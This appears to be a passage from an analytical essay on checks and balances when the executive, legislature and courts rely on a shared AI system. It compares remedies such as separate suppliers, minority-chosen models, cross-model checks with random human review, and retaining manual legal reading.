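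The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can inspect agencies' records and sue for access. It gives equal priority to requests from a committee's chair and its senior minority member. But the majority can reduce an auditor's budget. In 2025 House Republicans tried to cut GAO's funding from about $812 million to $415 million, and the cut failed because the Senate refused it.

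If auditors use the agencies' AI system for their analysis, they become less effective against this particular danger. They can limit the loss by still collecting their own evidence, for example by visiting the bridge.

### Courts that read executive power narrowly

Levinson and Pildes proposed that courts interpret grants of power to the executive more narrowly under unified government. A rival Congress will usually protest if an agency stretches a vague law, so a court can defer somewhat to the agency. When Congress is friendly, the court may be the only body likely to object. The proposal reduces the harm an unchecked executive can do, without trying to restore Congress's motive to check it.

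American judges have not openly adopted this rule, and doing so would be awkward because they would have to say that the same words changed meaning after an election. The Supreme Court has instead demanded clear authorization from Congress for major policies, whoever is in power. It limited the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over power plants in 2022, when Democrats held Congress and the presidency, and applied the same approach to student debt relief in 2023, after Republicans had won the House.

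A version of the rule for shared AI would be harder to apply, because judges know which party controls Congress but generally don't know which software the agency and the committee used. Courts could require both to disclose it, or apply the narrow reading in every case.

A general rule would protect against errors that nobody has noticed. A judge who starts from the view that "repair" means fixing something would rule against the cameras even if no lawyer, clerk or AI system had found the definition forty pages later. But the rule would also stop agencies from doing some useful things that Congress meant to allow, and it would have no effect until somebody sued.

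### Looser parties

Reformers have tried to free legislators from their parties by changing primaries, campaign finance and the powers of party leaders. Alaska introduced a single primary for candidates of all parties, followed by a ranked-choice general election. Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican who had voted to convict Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial, won re-election under it in 2022. But her win is weak evidence that such reforms work, because it is a single case. In 2014, Eric McGhee and colleagues compared state primaries and found that opening them to more voters had little if any effect on how extreme the winners were.

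Independent-minded legislators also don't necessarily defend Congress's power. Elinson observes that even majorities opposed to the president have not defended it for long.

This remedy transfers least well to a shared AI system because it almost entirely changes legislators' motives. A legislator who no longer fears the party leadership will act on more of the errors that staff find, but the staff will not find many more of them, except perhaps because members with different concerns ask different questions.

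### Different suppliers for different branches

Writing on AI and checks and balances has mostly addressed divisions of power other than the one between branches of government. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among people, the state, companies and AI systems, and treats the state as a single actor. The measures below apply the logic of the party remedies and the AI experiments to branches that share an AI system, and nobody has tested them in that setting.

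There also seems to be no public record of a legislature, court or audit office adopting any of them in 2025 or 2026 to keep its judgment separate from the executive's. Some institutions have taken similar steps for other reasons. The House and Senate each approve the AI products they use, New Jersey's courts run a tool on their own network, and Senate staff can have a second chatbot alongside Copilot.

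The most obvious remedy is for each branch to use a different company's model. This restores independent judgment only where the models make different mistakes, and rival companies' models often make the same ones. A branch would also need to know which model each product runs on.

Buyers could test for this before choosing a model. Suppose the agency's model gets 80 of 100 legal questions right, and a committee is considering two models to check its answers.

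| Candidate for the committee | Questions right | Agency model's 20 mistakes it avoids | False alarms on the other 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model with independent mistakes | 75 | 15 | 20 |
| Stronger model with mostly the same mistakes | 90 | 12 | 2 |

A committee that looks only at accuracy would choose the stronger model and catch fewer of the agency's errors. But the weaker model would also raise twenty false alarms that staff would have to check. After a few weeks, they might stop taking its objections seriously. Using different suppliers also requires separate contracts, security reviews and training. And a useful difference between two models may disappear with the next update.

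### Separate control, and a choice for the minority

Control over purchasing and instructions protects a branch from a different danger, executive influence over its tools. A legislature with its own contract can keep a product the president dislikes. It can also write its own standing instructions, such as telling the model to look for limits on an agency's authority before looking for arguments in the agency's favor.

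Separate contracts don't remove mistakes built into the model. They also require technical staff, whom small courts and legislatures may not be able to afford. Under unified government, the majority party would write the instructions for every branch.

Congress could reduce that problem by letting the minority party choose and configure some models. House rules offer a precedent, since they let the minority select up to a third of a committee's professional staff. Money is not a serious obstacle, because House offices spend little on chatbot subscriptions. Getting approval for sensitive data would be harder, because the officials who grant it work for a chamber the majority runs.

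Letting minority staff choose their own AI system is the AI measure most like an opposition right, and it could improve judgment as well as protect the minority's power to investigate. But the staff might choose the most popular product, which the agency they are investigating probably uses too. They might also choose a model that produces the findings they want. If it flagged every contract as suspect, it would be of little use as a check, even though it was independent of the executive.

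### Comparing answers and checking by hand

An audit office could regularly ask several models the same questions, with prompts written for and against the agency, and send any disagreements to human experts. This would catch some errors and show which models tend to fail on the same questions. The main risk is that the office would trust an answer because the models agree on it, when they all share the same mistake.

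Reviewers would therefore also need to examine some answers on which all the models agree. Random checks can find common blind spots but would probably miss an agency that carefully exploits a rare one. If 4% of the answers the models agree on contain a mistake that a careful lawyer would recognize, lawyers who check 50 at random have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If an agency has learned to exploit a weakness that affects one answer in a thousand, a sample of the same size has only about a 5% chance of including a case.

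Those lawyers must still be able to read a statute without help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) gives some reason to worry that they may lose this skill if they rely on AI. At four Polish centers, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centers introduced an AI system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else may have caused the drop, and reading statutes is a different skill.

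Legislatures and courts could reserve a share of their work to be done without AI, much as airlines have pilots fly manually to stay in practice. In the bridge case, one aide would read the whole statute and write down any concerns before seeing the agency's memo or a chatbot's answer. This takes staff time, which committees already lack. Staff under pressure may use AI anyway, and a supervisor who sees only the finished memo could not easily tell. Offices could ask for marked-up copies of the statute, but staff who resent the exercise may not keep much skill from it.

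### The case for one common system

A single system for all three branches would be cheaper to buy and secure. It would also give citizens more consistent treatment, because an agency and a court would start from the same account of the law. Small courts and minority-party legislators would get a tool as good as the president's, whereas the executive could easily outspend them all if each office bought its own.

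The best argument for a common system is that experts could test it more thoroughly. If the government can pay for 1,000 hours of expert testing a year, one system would get all 1,000 hours, while four would get 250 each. Testers might then miss a flaw in all four that they would have found in the common system. Fixing a flaw in the common system would also fix it for every branch at once. Several poorly understood systems could be less safe than one that experts know well, especially if the separate systems make similar mistakes anyway.

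But the inspectors' own mistakes would then reach every branch too, as would any secret bias they failed to find. Control over updates also matters more when the branches share a system. An executive that ran the system for everyone could change the advice its overseers receive, whereas a supplier under separate contracts would have to change several products to do the same.

As a compromise, the branches could share a well-inspected system for routine work, such as searching records and sorting mail, and require people to do a separate first reading when one branch reviews another. This would keep most of the savings and concentrate the extra cost on the cases where independence matters. Someone would still have to decide which cases those are. If the majority in Congress decided this under unified government, it could classify an awkward review of its own president's agencies as routine.
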